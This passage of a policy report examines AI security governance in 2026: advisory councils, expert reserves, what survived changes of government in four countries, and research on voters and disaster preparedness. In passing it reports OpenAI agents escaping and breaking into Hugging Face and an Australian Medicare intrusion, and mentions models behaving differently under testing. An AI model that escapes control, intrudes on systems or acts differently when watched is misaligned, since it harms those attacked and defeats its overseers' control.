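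Only one of the first 13 members of President Trump's science and technology council, the physicist John Martinis, was a university scientist. The American Institute of Physics considers this a striking departure from earlier presidents' councils, but notes that the council can have up to 24 members and that the White House promised more appointments. Seven of the 13 were chief executives or co-founders of technology companies and two were technology investors, according to R&D World's *How one corner of Silicon Valley captured Trump's science and tech council*. Scientific American counted at least nine billionaires among the members. The order that set up the council requires members with "diverse perspectives and expertise", as AERA's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) points out.

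All 13 had a financial interest in the growth of AI, and five of them were worth a combined $874 billion, according to R&D World's *A financial stake in AI* (2026). Dell, for example, whose chief executive is on the council, had at least $43 billion in unfilled orders for AI servers.

Whether this matters depends on the question the president asks. If he wanted to know how quickly a cloud company could find and disconnect an escaped model, Ellison and Sergey Brin of Google could give him a better answer than almost any professor could. If he asked whether the government should be able to delay a dangerous model, Meta and Google could lose sales directly, and Nvidia, Oracle and Dell could lose orders for chips and servers. Members with a stake in a question usually leave the room, but that wouldn't work on this council because every member would have to leave.

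#### The reserve of outside experts

NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 2026, provides for a reserve of outside AI experts. It puts the government's personnel office in charge, in coordination with the Department of Homeland Security, and gives officials 120 days, until October, to "initiate efforts" to set up the reserve. A few meetings could satisfy that requirement, and the memorandum sets no date by which the reserve must be ready to help.

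A reserve is still a good idea because a government rarely needs 50 people who can read an AI agent's logs, but may need all of them in the same week. But most such people work for AI developers. If an OpenAI agent escaped again, the best-qualified reservists might work for OpenAI or for a competitor eager to see OpenAI's logs. The memorandum has no rules on members' pay, their shares or who may call them up. Officials should settle those points before an emergency, because a dispute over confidentiality during one would delay the response by hours.

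### Too few experts and too little authority

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, argues that the shortage goes well beyond emergencies. Its paper *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames low pay, slow hiring and a lack of legal authority. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at $195,200, while median software engineers at AI companies earn more than $500,000. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

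The institute's best example is CAISI, which had 20 to 30 full-time employees. The commerce secretary had given it six broad tasks, and the AI Action Plan then added 15 more, from testing models for biological dangers to helping rewrite the government's playbooks for cyber incidents. CAISI had received $30 million since its founding and had no regular annual funding from Congress.

Several other government offices and posts with AI expertise also lack a basis in statute, so a new administration could close or redirect them. They include the State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats, which watches for hostile uses of new technology, and most of the network of chief AI officers in federal agencies. The institute mainly fears that Democrats would use them for diversity programmes, but its argument applies equally to a Republican president who loses interest in biological weapons.

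The institute wants Congress to give CAISI $50–100 million a year and a legal mandate. CAISI would send a quarterly report to senior security officials and congressional leaders, and would have "interagency levers" to bring other departments together. The institute also proposes a part-time "Tech Force Reserve", whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. This would avoid the pay problem but bring back the conflicts of interest.

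Some of the evidence is weaker than the proposals. The institute argues that a small office could have predicted AI's demand for electricity years earlier by extending "straight lines on graphs", but this is easy to say in hindsight about trends that continued. The improvised export controls of June 2026 are better evidence that the government lacked foresight.

Pay also cannot be the whole explanation. Britain's AISI built its technical team with a salary limit close to the American one. By the institute's own account, the existing Tech Force programme, which places technologists in agencies for a year or two, drew more than 35,000 expressions of interest in a month for about 1,000 places. Many of those people may not have been AI experts, but the response suggests that a clear mission and a quick application process can partly make up for lower pay.

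Congress required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026 (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The committee must meet every quarter, assess where AI is heading and what risks it brings, and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. Because the law requires the committee, a defence secretary cannot simply cancel it. But it belongs to one department and must also plan how that department adopts AI, so it is unlikely to spend much time on hospitals and water companies.

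### Scientists who assess the evidence

Scientific assessments are more independent of government. The *International AI Safety Report* began with the 2023 Bletchley summit, where governments agreed to support a shared review of the science. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition. A panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave advice, but the writers decided what to include. The report summarises the evidence and doesn't recommend policies.

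This restraint makes the report useful to governments that disagree about regulation. Officials in countries without a strong testing institute can also use it to learn what researchers know about biological misuse or about models that behave differently in tests. They still have to decide how to act on that knowledge, and they have no duty to explain what they did with it.

The report's yearly schedule is too slow for the field, so Bengio's team added two shorter updates in late 2025. Even so, the February 2026 edition appeared two months before Mythos and five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anyone who relied on it that summer would have missed the year's most important incidents.

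The UN General Assembly created a newer body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may have the same nationality or employer. They produce a yearly report that should inform policy without prescribing it. The panel gives a voice to countries that have no frontier developer, but the General Assembly excluded military uses of AI from the panel's remit. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, voted against appointing the members in February 2026. Neither the UN panel nor Bengio's group can require a company to show it an unreleased model.

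The US National Academies move faster. They are private, non-profit institutions that have advised the country under a charter from Congress since 1863. On 24 June 2026, less than three months after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, they published a "rapid expert consultation" on AI and cybersecurity, a short publication by a few specialists, instead of a full study. That was fast for a scientific body, but President Trump signed his order on testing the same month, so the consultation probably came too late to shape it.

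It argued that restricting access to the strongest models can give defenders time, which governments should use to shorten the period in which attackers have the advantage. Galvin reports that Nadya Bliss of Arizona State University, a co-author, also warned that companies will keep putting new products ahead of security unless their incentives change. A family fund paid for the work, so agencies could not set its conclusions, but they also did not have to respond to them.

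### Speed and access against independence

The table compares the main bodies on the points that affect how freely they can advise and how long they can keep doing it.

| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | What the public sees | Must the government reply? | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Taskforce and AI Cabinet Committee | Prime Minister | Government | Announcements, but not committee papers | No | As long as the Prime Minister wants |
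| NSCAI | Congress and two cabinet secretaries | Congress | Five reports | Partly, on advice for the Pentagon | Three years |
| President's council | President | Government | Reports and some meetings | No | Two years, unless the president renews it |
| NSPM-11 reserve | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No | Not specified |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Chair chooses writers; governments nominate a panel | Mainly Britain, which runs the secretariat | Full report | No | Yearly, while governments support it |
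| UN panel | General Assembly | UN and donors | Yearly report | No | No end date; members serve three years |
| National Academies' consultation | The Academies | A family fund | Full publication | No | One publication |

Speed and access to leaders mattered most on the last weekend of November 2026, when AISI's directors sent Burnham their warning letter. By Monday evening he had announced the new Cabinet committee and written to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs (Burnham (2026), in *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI*). No temporary commission or UN panel could have got a Prime Minister to act within a day. The directors' letter gave him a technical basis for a decision he was ready to make, though it was not the only cause.

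The same weekend also showed the risk of relying on AI company heads for advice. On the Saturday, Burnham asked the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind how worried they were and what governments should do. They know more than almost anyone about unreleased models, but they also run companies that any new rules would affect. A Prime Minister needs advice from people with nothing to gain from the answer.

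Independence and continuity mattered more after the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had finished its work. Some of its members and staff formed a successor that kept tracking the original 82 recommendations. In October 2025, the successor's *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (Ma, 2025) found that the government had fully implemented about 35% of them, down from 48% a year earlier. Roughly ten recommendations that had counted as fully implemented no longer did. An adviser who serves at the president's pleasure would have had little reason to publish the 35% figure, and a commission that had closed could not have calculated it. The successor has no power to reverse the decline, but it has made Congress and the public aware of it.

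In late 2026 Britain had excellent access but very little continuity. AISI's letter requires no reply. A modest improvement would be to treat AISI's advice like a report from MPs. By convention, ministers answer a Commons committee's recommendations within about two months, so the AI security report that Byrne's committee published in mid-November should get a formal reply in January 2027.

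## What happened to AI security policy when governments changed

A Prime Minister can set up a Cabinet committee over a weekend, but a successor need not keep it. Between July 2024 and July 2026, the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia all held elections or changed leaders while their AI security policies were still new. Only Labour's victory in Britain in July 2024 and Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025 put a different party in charge. Much of what lapsed did so while the party that had proposed it was still in power.

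### The United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 was the closest the US government has come to compulsory reporting by AI developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies training models above a very high threshold of computing power had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the models' weights and what their red teams had found. But an executive order needs no vote in Congress, so the next president can revoke it without one.

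Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). The same order revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda in total, according to a follow-up order in March, *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025). Also in March, Trump formally notified the Speaker of the House that the AI order had been revoked, in a letter published as *House Document 119-28* (White House, 2025).

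The reporting duties ended immediately because nothing else required the reports. The Commerce Department had proposed a regulation in September 2024 to require regular reports, but had not finished it when Biden left office. A finished regulation would have taken longer to undo, since an agency normally has to consult the public before repealing one.

The AI Safety Institute survived the change of administration. Its first director left in February 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to help protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. Its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which dated from August 2024, continued. Its survival was uncertain at the time. Horizon notes that in mid-2025 the president's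 science adviser, Michael Kratsios, named the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as places where some of its evaluation work could move.

CISA, the cyber defence agency, has a much stronger legal basis than CAISI because Congress created it in a 2018 law that Trump signed. It still exists, but it lost about a third of its staff in a year and went through three acting directors. Horizon points out that it has had no recent Senate-confirmed director. An acting director can run daily operations but is poorly placed to start a three-year programme.

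In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The board was then examining how Chinese hackers had got into American phone companies. Trump had not revoked the 2021 order that called for the board, but the board had no members left.

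By June 2026, seventeen months after the revocation, the same president was asking companies to let officials test their models before release, but taking part was now voluntary. It is hard to show that the gap caused harm, because Anthropic told the government about Mythos without a legal duty to do so, and OpenAI could not have reported the Hugging Face break-in before noticing it. But officials missed months of practice reading developers' test results, which would have better prepared them to decide in June 2026 which models needed restrictions.

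### The United Kingdom

#### A new name and a missing bill

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023, and Labour kept it after winning power eight months later. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the institute would study how people could use AI for weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department.

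The change narrowed AISI's work less than critics of the new name feared. Kyle told it to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", and set up a team on criminal misuse that would work with the Home Office. He also kept dangers from the models themselves within its scope, so it could keep studying loss of control. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, still called it the AI Safety Institute in a question he put down in July 2026 (Lords Whips, *Oral Questions*, 2026).

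In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The new government repeated the promise more cautiously in its first King's Speech, which sets out a government's planned laws. That November, Kyle said the planned AI bill would make the companies' testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

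People expected a draft of the UK's AI bill by the end of 2024. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* reports that the government then delayed the bill for at least a year so that it could cover more subjects, including copyright. Widening the bill was probably a mistake if the government's aim was to pass it, because musicians and publishers were already in dispute with the technology industry over copyright. About 20 months after the government promised the bill, there was "no bill, no consultation and very little comment", according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*. IAPP's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill* reports that the next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention an AI bill.

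No one ever announced that the bill had been dropped. When peers reminded ministers of the manifesto, in a debate transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the government said that most AI should be regulated where people use it. In September 2026 the AI minister, Narayan (2026), wrote to MPs that he was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Without an announced cancellation, Parliament had no decision to debate, and MPs and peers could only keep asking when the bill would arrive.

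#### The end of a department

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026. He was Britain's seventh in ten years, according to The Stack's *UK tech industry pleads don't do it to rumours of DSIT's demise* (2026). On his first day, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had existed for 41 months. In *Machinery of Government changes*, the government argued that technology was not a separate sector of the economy, and that a stronger centre would help it deliver its main priorities.

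The move split related work across three departments. AISI and AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, while research funding and the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI, went to an enlarged business department. Digital government went to the culture department, and SC Magazine UK reports that cybersecurity policy did too. The people who test whether a model can attack a hospital therefore now work in a different department from the people drafting the law on hospitals' cyber defences.

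The next day, Clement-Jones asked the government what the abolition meant for AISI, the Sovereign AI Fund, the Government Digital Service and the main research funder, UK Research and Innovation. Saran (2026) reports in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that peers pressed ministers to clarify both funding and strategy. One peer called the reorganisation a "phenomenal waste of time", and another warned that "12 months is an eternity in AI". Baroness Anderson, answering for the government, promised "a more coherent, agile and effective" structure, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*.

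The most detailed criticism came from Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argues that the department had finally recovered from the disruption of being created and now had to start again. The AI minister used to belong to one department that covered the whole subject, but now divides his time between two, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. Dunlop adds that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once new computer systems, pay rises to match colleagues' salaries and lost working time are included. Kattel (2026), in *The Moving Ministry*, notes that the institute's older estimate for the direct cost of a new department or a typical merger was only about £15 million. Nobody has published a figure for the DSIT reorganisation.

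The disruption lasted a few months. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs complained that they could not tell where the department's teams would end up, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs* (2026). The government told the Commons science committee that some functions still had no settled home after seven weeks, in a letter summarised in MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director that it had asked in July to meet the institute and got no confirmation until September. The committee did not blame the reorganisation, though the delay coincided with it.

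AISI's own work seems to have suffered much less. AISI dealt quickly with its testing accident, which came to light eight days after the department closed. Peers' fears about money also proved wrong, at least for security, because the October Budget included new money for AI testing and cyber defence. The change of Prime Minister more clearly disrupted the National Cyber Action Plan, which the government postponed when Keir Starmer resigned.

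#### Who was in charge

Each secretary of state at the department served a shorter term than the last. Michelle Donelan held the post for 17 months, with a colleague covering her maternity leave, Kyle held it for 14, and Liz Kendall for about 10. Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle* reports that Kendall and the science minister, Patrick Vallance, both left their posts at the department in July 2026. A secretary of state who stays for 10 months has time to announce a bill but rarely to see it through Parliament.

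There was more continuity lower down. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the department since September 2025, kept the AI brief under Burnham at a higher rank, according to Government Technology's *No Tech Minister in Burnham's new government*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director in 2026, had been Sunak's AI adviser. Vallance returned within days to chair the AI Taskforce. Most of the people who understood the subject stayed, but Burnham was not obliged to keep any of them.

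### Canada

Canada came closest to passing a broad AI law. In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. Companies responsible for "high-impact" AI systems would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm, keep records and tell the minister if a system caused serious harm or was likely to. Fines could have reached C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater.

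On 6 January 2025 Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued. This ended the session and killed all government bills that had not passed, including C-27, which was still in committee after two and a half years in the House of Commons. Mark Carney succeeded Trudeau as Liberal leader, won the April election and did not reintroduce the bill's AI provisions.

The parliamentary calendar alone probably doesn't explain the AI bill's failure, because ministers chose to revive another bill that died in the same prorogation. That bill, C-26, would have set cybersecurity duties for operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and pipelines. Carney's government reintroduced it almost unchanged as C-8 in June 2025. C-26 had nearly finished its passage and had few opponents, whereas the AI bill had many.

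In place of the AI law, Canada has a voluntary 2023 code of conduct for advanced AI and the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Trudeau's government launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The institute can study dangerous models but cannot require companies to report incidents. Carney also appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, who said within weeks that he wanted less emphasis on regulation and more on economic benefits.

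### Australia

Australia dropped its proposed rules without a change of government. In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. They would have required developers and users of such systems to test them, keep records, make sure people could intervene, and show that they had complied. Husic's department also suggested applying the guardrails to the most general models, regardless of how people used them.

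Anthony Albanese won a second term in May 2025 with a bigger majority. Husic lost his place in the ministry in a dispute between party factions over posts, unrelated to AI, and Tim Ayres replaced him. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws already covered the risks. The National AI Plan of December 2025 omitted the guardrails and promised a safety institute instead.

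Eleven months later, after the Medicare intrusion, Albanese promised a regulator and new legislation. Under the same Prime Minister, the government had proposed binding rules, abandoned them and promised new ones in little more than two years. The original guardrails would probably not have prevented the intrusion, because Husic's department had designed them for systems that companies supply or use in Australia, and this agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was running for itself in America.

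### What best predicted survival

| Measure | Legal form | Change | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reporting duties of 2023 | Executive order | Biden to Trump | Revoked on the first day |
| US AI Safety Institute | Created by the Commerce Department | Biden to Trump | Renamed and kept |
| CISA | Statute | Biden to Trump | Kept, but lost about a third of its staff |
| US Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | Biden to Trump | Members dismissed |
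| UK AI Safety Institute | Part of a department | Sunak to Starmer, then to Burnham | Kept, renamed, later moved |
| UK AI bill | Manifesto promise | Starmer to Burnham | Never introduced |
| UK science and technology department | Prime Minister's decision | Starmer to Burnham | Abolished, functions split |
| Canada's AI and Data Act | Bill in committee | Trudeau to Carney | Lapsed, not revived |
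| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Funded programme | Trudeau to Carney | Kept |
| Australia's mandatory guardrails | Official proposal | Albanese re-elected, new minister | Dropped |

An AI body does not need a statute to survive a change of government, and a statute is not enough to protect it. The British and American testing institutes had no statute and survived periods of political hostility or indifference. CISA, the only body in the table with a statute, kept its existence and its legal duties but lost many of the people who carried them out. Laws can also expire. A 2015 American law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats lapsed in September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time, and it was out of force for about six weeks.

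Budget size does not explain much either. CAISI survived on a small budget, while CISA's budget, in the billions, may have made it a more attractive target for cuts. A large budget did help in Britain, where AISI had enough good staff by July 2024 that closing it would have wasted a visible investment.

Reputation fits the institutes' survival better. In a Lords exchange transcribed by Westminster Brief, a peer noted that Sunak had set up AISI and that Labour supported it, and called it one of the world's leading bodies in its field. The minister agreed that it was important. CAISI had allies among the companies it tested, including OpenAI. But businesses and scientists had also warmly welcomed the British science department, and City AM reports that trade groups wrote to Burnham before he took office to call its closure "the wrong change at the wrong time". Reputation is also an unreliable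 explanation, because people tend to speak well of an institution that has survived.

The demands a measure placed on companies predicted its fate better than any of these factors. Four of the measures would have placed duties on AI developers, and all four were revoked, abandoned or never introduced. The three testing institutes that existed before a change of government all survived it, and Australia announced a fourth in the same plan that omitted its guardrails. An institute costs little, gives ministers someone to call in a crisis and requires only cooperation from companies, while a duty to report faces opponents with the legal resources to fight it.

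This pattern rests on a handful of cases, so it should not carry much weight. Only one of the four duties was ever in force, and unfinished measures are easy to drop. The four countries also influenced one another. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders in Paris against excessive regulation of AI, and Kyle announced AISI's new name three days later. If all four governments were responding to the same pressure from Washington and the same hopes for economic growth, they are closer to one observation than four. No hostile successor government in these countries has yet tried to ignore or repeal a finished law on frontier AI, so the cases don't show whether a statute would hold up.

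### When reversal is right

Voters are entitled to change AI security policy. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, so Trump's voters had been told of the plan. The order was also a weak foundation for permanent rules. Congress had never voted on it, and it used a defence production law to collect information from software companies. Many of its instructions were one-off tasks that agencies had already completed.

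Canada's bill had serious faults. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations, so companies could not tell from the text whether it applied to them. The official enforcing it would have worked for the minister responsible for promoting the industry. The bill did not apply to products controlled by the defence department or the intelligence services. Trudeau's government wrote it before ChatGPT existed and later tried to add general-purpose models. A new government that wanted a good law might reasonably have started again, though Carney's did not in its first months.

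There is also a respectable case for Burnham's reorganisation. Kattel, who studies public administration, contrasts Britain with continental European countries, where the law fixes the structure of ministries and changing it can take years. Easy change lets a government experiment, although it can also become a way of looking busy. Kattel argues that innovation depends on stable organisations that build up expertise. Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) reports that a former government adviser saw the closure as a possible "fresh start" for science funding. For AISI, a place near the Prime Minister may be worth the upheaval. Burnham answered a letter from its directors within a day in November, and they might have waited longer if it had gone through a science department.

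The closure may have had more to do with Whitehall politics than with voters. City AM's sources said the idea came from inside the Cabinet Office, which had lost its digital teams to the science department in 2024. The Cabinet Office may have wanted those teams back, but they have since moved to the culture department.

A new government that ends a measure can still assign the work to someone else. Trump replaced the 2023 order with his own within three days of taking office, but he didn't assign any agency to collect developers' test results. Kyle was more careful when he removed bias from AISI's remit. He told MPs which programmes in his department would deal with it, though the department itself closed 17 months later.

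## Research on voters, elections and preparation for disasters

A leader can have a rational reason to neglect security. Preparation costs money now, and most of its benefits come later, perhaps when another party is in power. When it works, voters don't see the benefit, because the disaster doesn't happen or does less damage than it would have.

### A leader with two years left

Suppose a leader faces an election in two years, and each year there is a 5% chance of a cyberattack that disables the country's hospitals and does £20 billion of harm. The government could replace the hospitals' oldest computers for £1 billion. The work would take a year and would halve the harm from any attack in the following ten years.

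The expected saving is 5% of £10 billion, or £500 million, in each protected year. Over ten years that makes £5 billion, five times the cost. But only one of those ten years comes before the election, and there is a 95% chance of no attack in that year. In that case, voters would have paid for computers that made no visible difference. If an attack did come, they would see £10 billion of harm, but not the other £10 billion that the computers had prevented.

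The leader could instead spend the £1 billion on a tax cut. Suppose the tax cut would raise the leader's share of the vote by one percentage point, and an attack on unprepared hospitals would lower it by four.

| | New computers | Tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm avoided over ten years | £5 billion | None |
| Chance of a benefit before the election | 5% | 100% |
| Expected effect on the vote | At most 0.2 points (5% × 4) | 1 point |

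Buying the computers would win more votes than a tax cut only if the chance of an attack were above 25% a year, so a leader who cared only about re-election would cut taxes. Real leaders also care about their country and their reputation, and some would buy the computers anyway. How strongly elections discourage this depends on whether voters really ignore preparation.

### Floods, storms and five presidential elections

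Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested this on the US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For most of the country's 3,141 counties, they gathered the vote share of the president's party, the damage from natural disasters, and federal spending in the three years before each election. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. In simplified form, their model is:

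*Vote share* = county effect + year effect + β₁ × damage + β₂ × relief + β₃ × preparedness + β₄ × previous vote share

With county and year effects, the model compares each county with itself over time, after allowing for changes that affected the whole country. It measures spending as the logarithm of dollars per person plus one, so a rise from $1 to $10 counts far more than a rise from $101 to $110.

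Voters rewarded relief spending. In the fuller version of the model, the coefficient on relief spending (β₂) was 0.454, meaning that an increase in a county's relief from $1 to $10 per person raised the president's party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points. That is roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. The estimate for preparedness spending was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

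Preparedness was nevertheless a good investment. A 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles cost about $6.7 million and reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%, or $49.4 million. That is a saving of $7.37 for every dollar spent. Including savings in later cycles raises the figure to about $15, assuming a 4% interest rate and defences that lose 6% of their value each year.

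The $15 figure is imprecise. The standard error behind it allows for a return of about $1.60 to $13 per dollar within one cycle. The figure is also an average over past projects, and the next project would probably save less because governments tend to do the most urgent work first. Even at the low end of the range, though, preparedness saves more than it costs. Over the period, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

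#### Why voters did not respond

The word "myopic" in the title is a little misleading. Voters rewarded relief from early in a president's term about as much as relief from the year before the election, so they had not simply forgotten the earlier relief. They also gave no credit for preparedness work that began and ended within a single term, or for especially large projects.

Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not relief for shared purposes such as clearing debris. Almost all preparedness spending is for shared purposes. Only 0.4% of it went to individuals, so Healy and Malhotra could not tell whether voters would reward preparedness spending in that form. This is discouraging for AI security, where nearly all the work, such as the testing of models by government institutes, is for shared purposes.

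Voters may also be behaving more sensibly than the results suggest. They can see that a family whose home has flooded needs help, but they can't easily tell whether a politician who spends on prevention is responding to a real danger or rewarding a friendly contractor.

#### Evidence that points the other way

Disaster relief does not always win votes. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the federal government paid out more than $94.8 billion, and the president's party still lost heavily in the 2006 and 2008 elections. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the botched rescue, which had dominated the news, rather than the payments that came later.

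Preparation may sometimes win votes, too. In the late 1990s an American programme called Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and community leaders in the work. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 percentage points better in those counties than elsewhere. Other differences between the counties could explain this, but it is a hint that people value preparation they have taken part in.

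Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller found in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011) that Germany's governing party gained about seven points in areas that received help after the 2002 Elbe flood. About a quarter of that gain survived until the next election, three years later, which is longer than we would expect if voters quickly forgot relief. Later evidence on preparedness is less encouraging. In surveys, Americans who lived with a high risk of fires or hurricanes were no more willing to pay for preparedness than those with little exposure.

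### Impatience or distrust

*Why do citizens discount the future?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2012) reports a survey experiment designed to separate two reasons voters might undervalue preparation, impatience and doubt that the benefits will ever arrive. A government can do little about impatience, but it could try to reduce doubt by making its promises more believable.

In one study, researchers described a reform of Social Security, the American state pension scheme, that would impose costs immediately to prevent a later crisis. Some people read that without the reform the crisis would come in five years, and others that it would come in 40. Support was nearly 20 percent higher among those who read five years, the researchers write on Good Authority, a political science website.

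Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that impatience caused the difference. People were unsure that the policy would work over such a long time or that later politicians would stick to it. The worry about later politicians is reasonable for AI security, given how quickly governments dropped the duties they had planned for developers.

Other researchers disagree with parts of this. When people chose between policies whose benefits would arrive after different numbers of electoral terms, they only slightly preferred earlier benefits, and their trust in politicians did not affect this preference. Gazmararian calls the evidence on citizens' time horizons mixed in *Valuing the Future*. One reason is that impatience is hard to measure. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* points out that standard questions tend not to separate a dislike of waiting from a dislike of risk.

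The most serious AI threats may be much less than 40 years away. Britain's NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, so delay should put voters off less than it did in the pension experiment, though distrust still could.

### Long quiet periods and sudden jumps

Elections are only part of the explanation, because most policy gets little attention from voters or senior politicians at any given time. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe how a legislature, which can debate only a few subjects at once, leaves the rest to small groups of officials, companies and specialist committees. Each group shares a view of its subject and makes minor adjustments to existing policy, sometimes for decades.

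A quiet period in policy ends when people start to see the subject differently, often after a shock. Newspapers cover it, and politicians who had ignored it want to be involved. Critics who lost the argument in one place take it to another, such as a court or a different committee. Each development attracts more attention, so policy can change more in a year than in the previous twenty. Baumgartner and Jones called this pattern "punctuated equilibrium". In later work on US budgets, they and their colleagues found the same pattern, with many tiny changes, a few enormous ones and surprisingly few of moderate size.

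Policy can change without a shock. American officials and utilities promoted nuclear power with little opposition until the late 1960s, when critics began to win the argument about safety. Utilities had stopped ordering new reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A shock may also achieve little if nobody has a proposal ready.

Baumgartner and Jones argued that a burst of attention often creates institutions that outlast it. This matters for preparedness because attention can disappear quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees and other flood defences as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The surveys asked slightly different questions, but that can hardly explain so large a fall.

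Healy and Malhotra give other examples of how a disaster can prompt preparation, and how that work can then stall. In January 2005 experts called the flood risk in California's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb", but the warning had little effect. A year after Katrina, 64% of the state's voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, including large majorities in places that would gain almost nothing from it. In New Orleans, the government began a project to improve the levees after a hurricane in 1965 and planned to finish it by 1978. The completion date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina struck.

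AI policy in 2026 looks like one of these jumps. Within a few months of Mythos and the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, governments that had avoided binding rules were promising to set up regulators and Cabinet committees. How long this lasts depends partly on what voters want.

### What Americans said in autumn 2026

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity".

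They also wanted the government to act. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a late-September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Of those surveyed, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

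It is easy to agree with a pollster, though, and neither poll asked people to give up a tax cut or a hospital ward. The many warnings about rogue AI agents in September probably raised the numbers too. The share of people who told Quinnipiac they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53%, hardly changed since March.

Partisan differences in concern about AI could also make preparation less stable. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. If one party becomes closely associated with the issue, the other has more reason to undo its preparations after winning an election.

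Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI in September. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% disapproved of how President Trump handled AI. A party could gain by earning the public's trust on AI, but Jacobs and Matthews would expect voters who trust neither party to discount a promise of future safety.

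### Did concern turn into votes?

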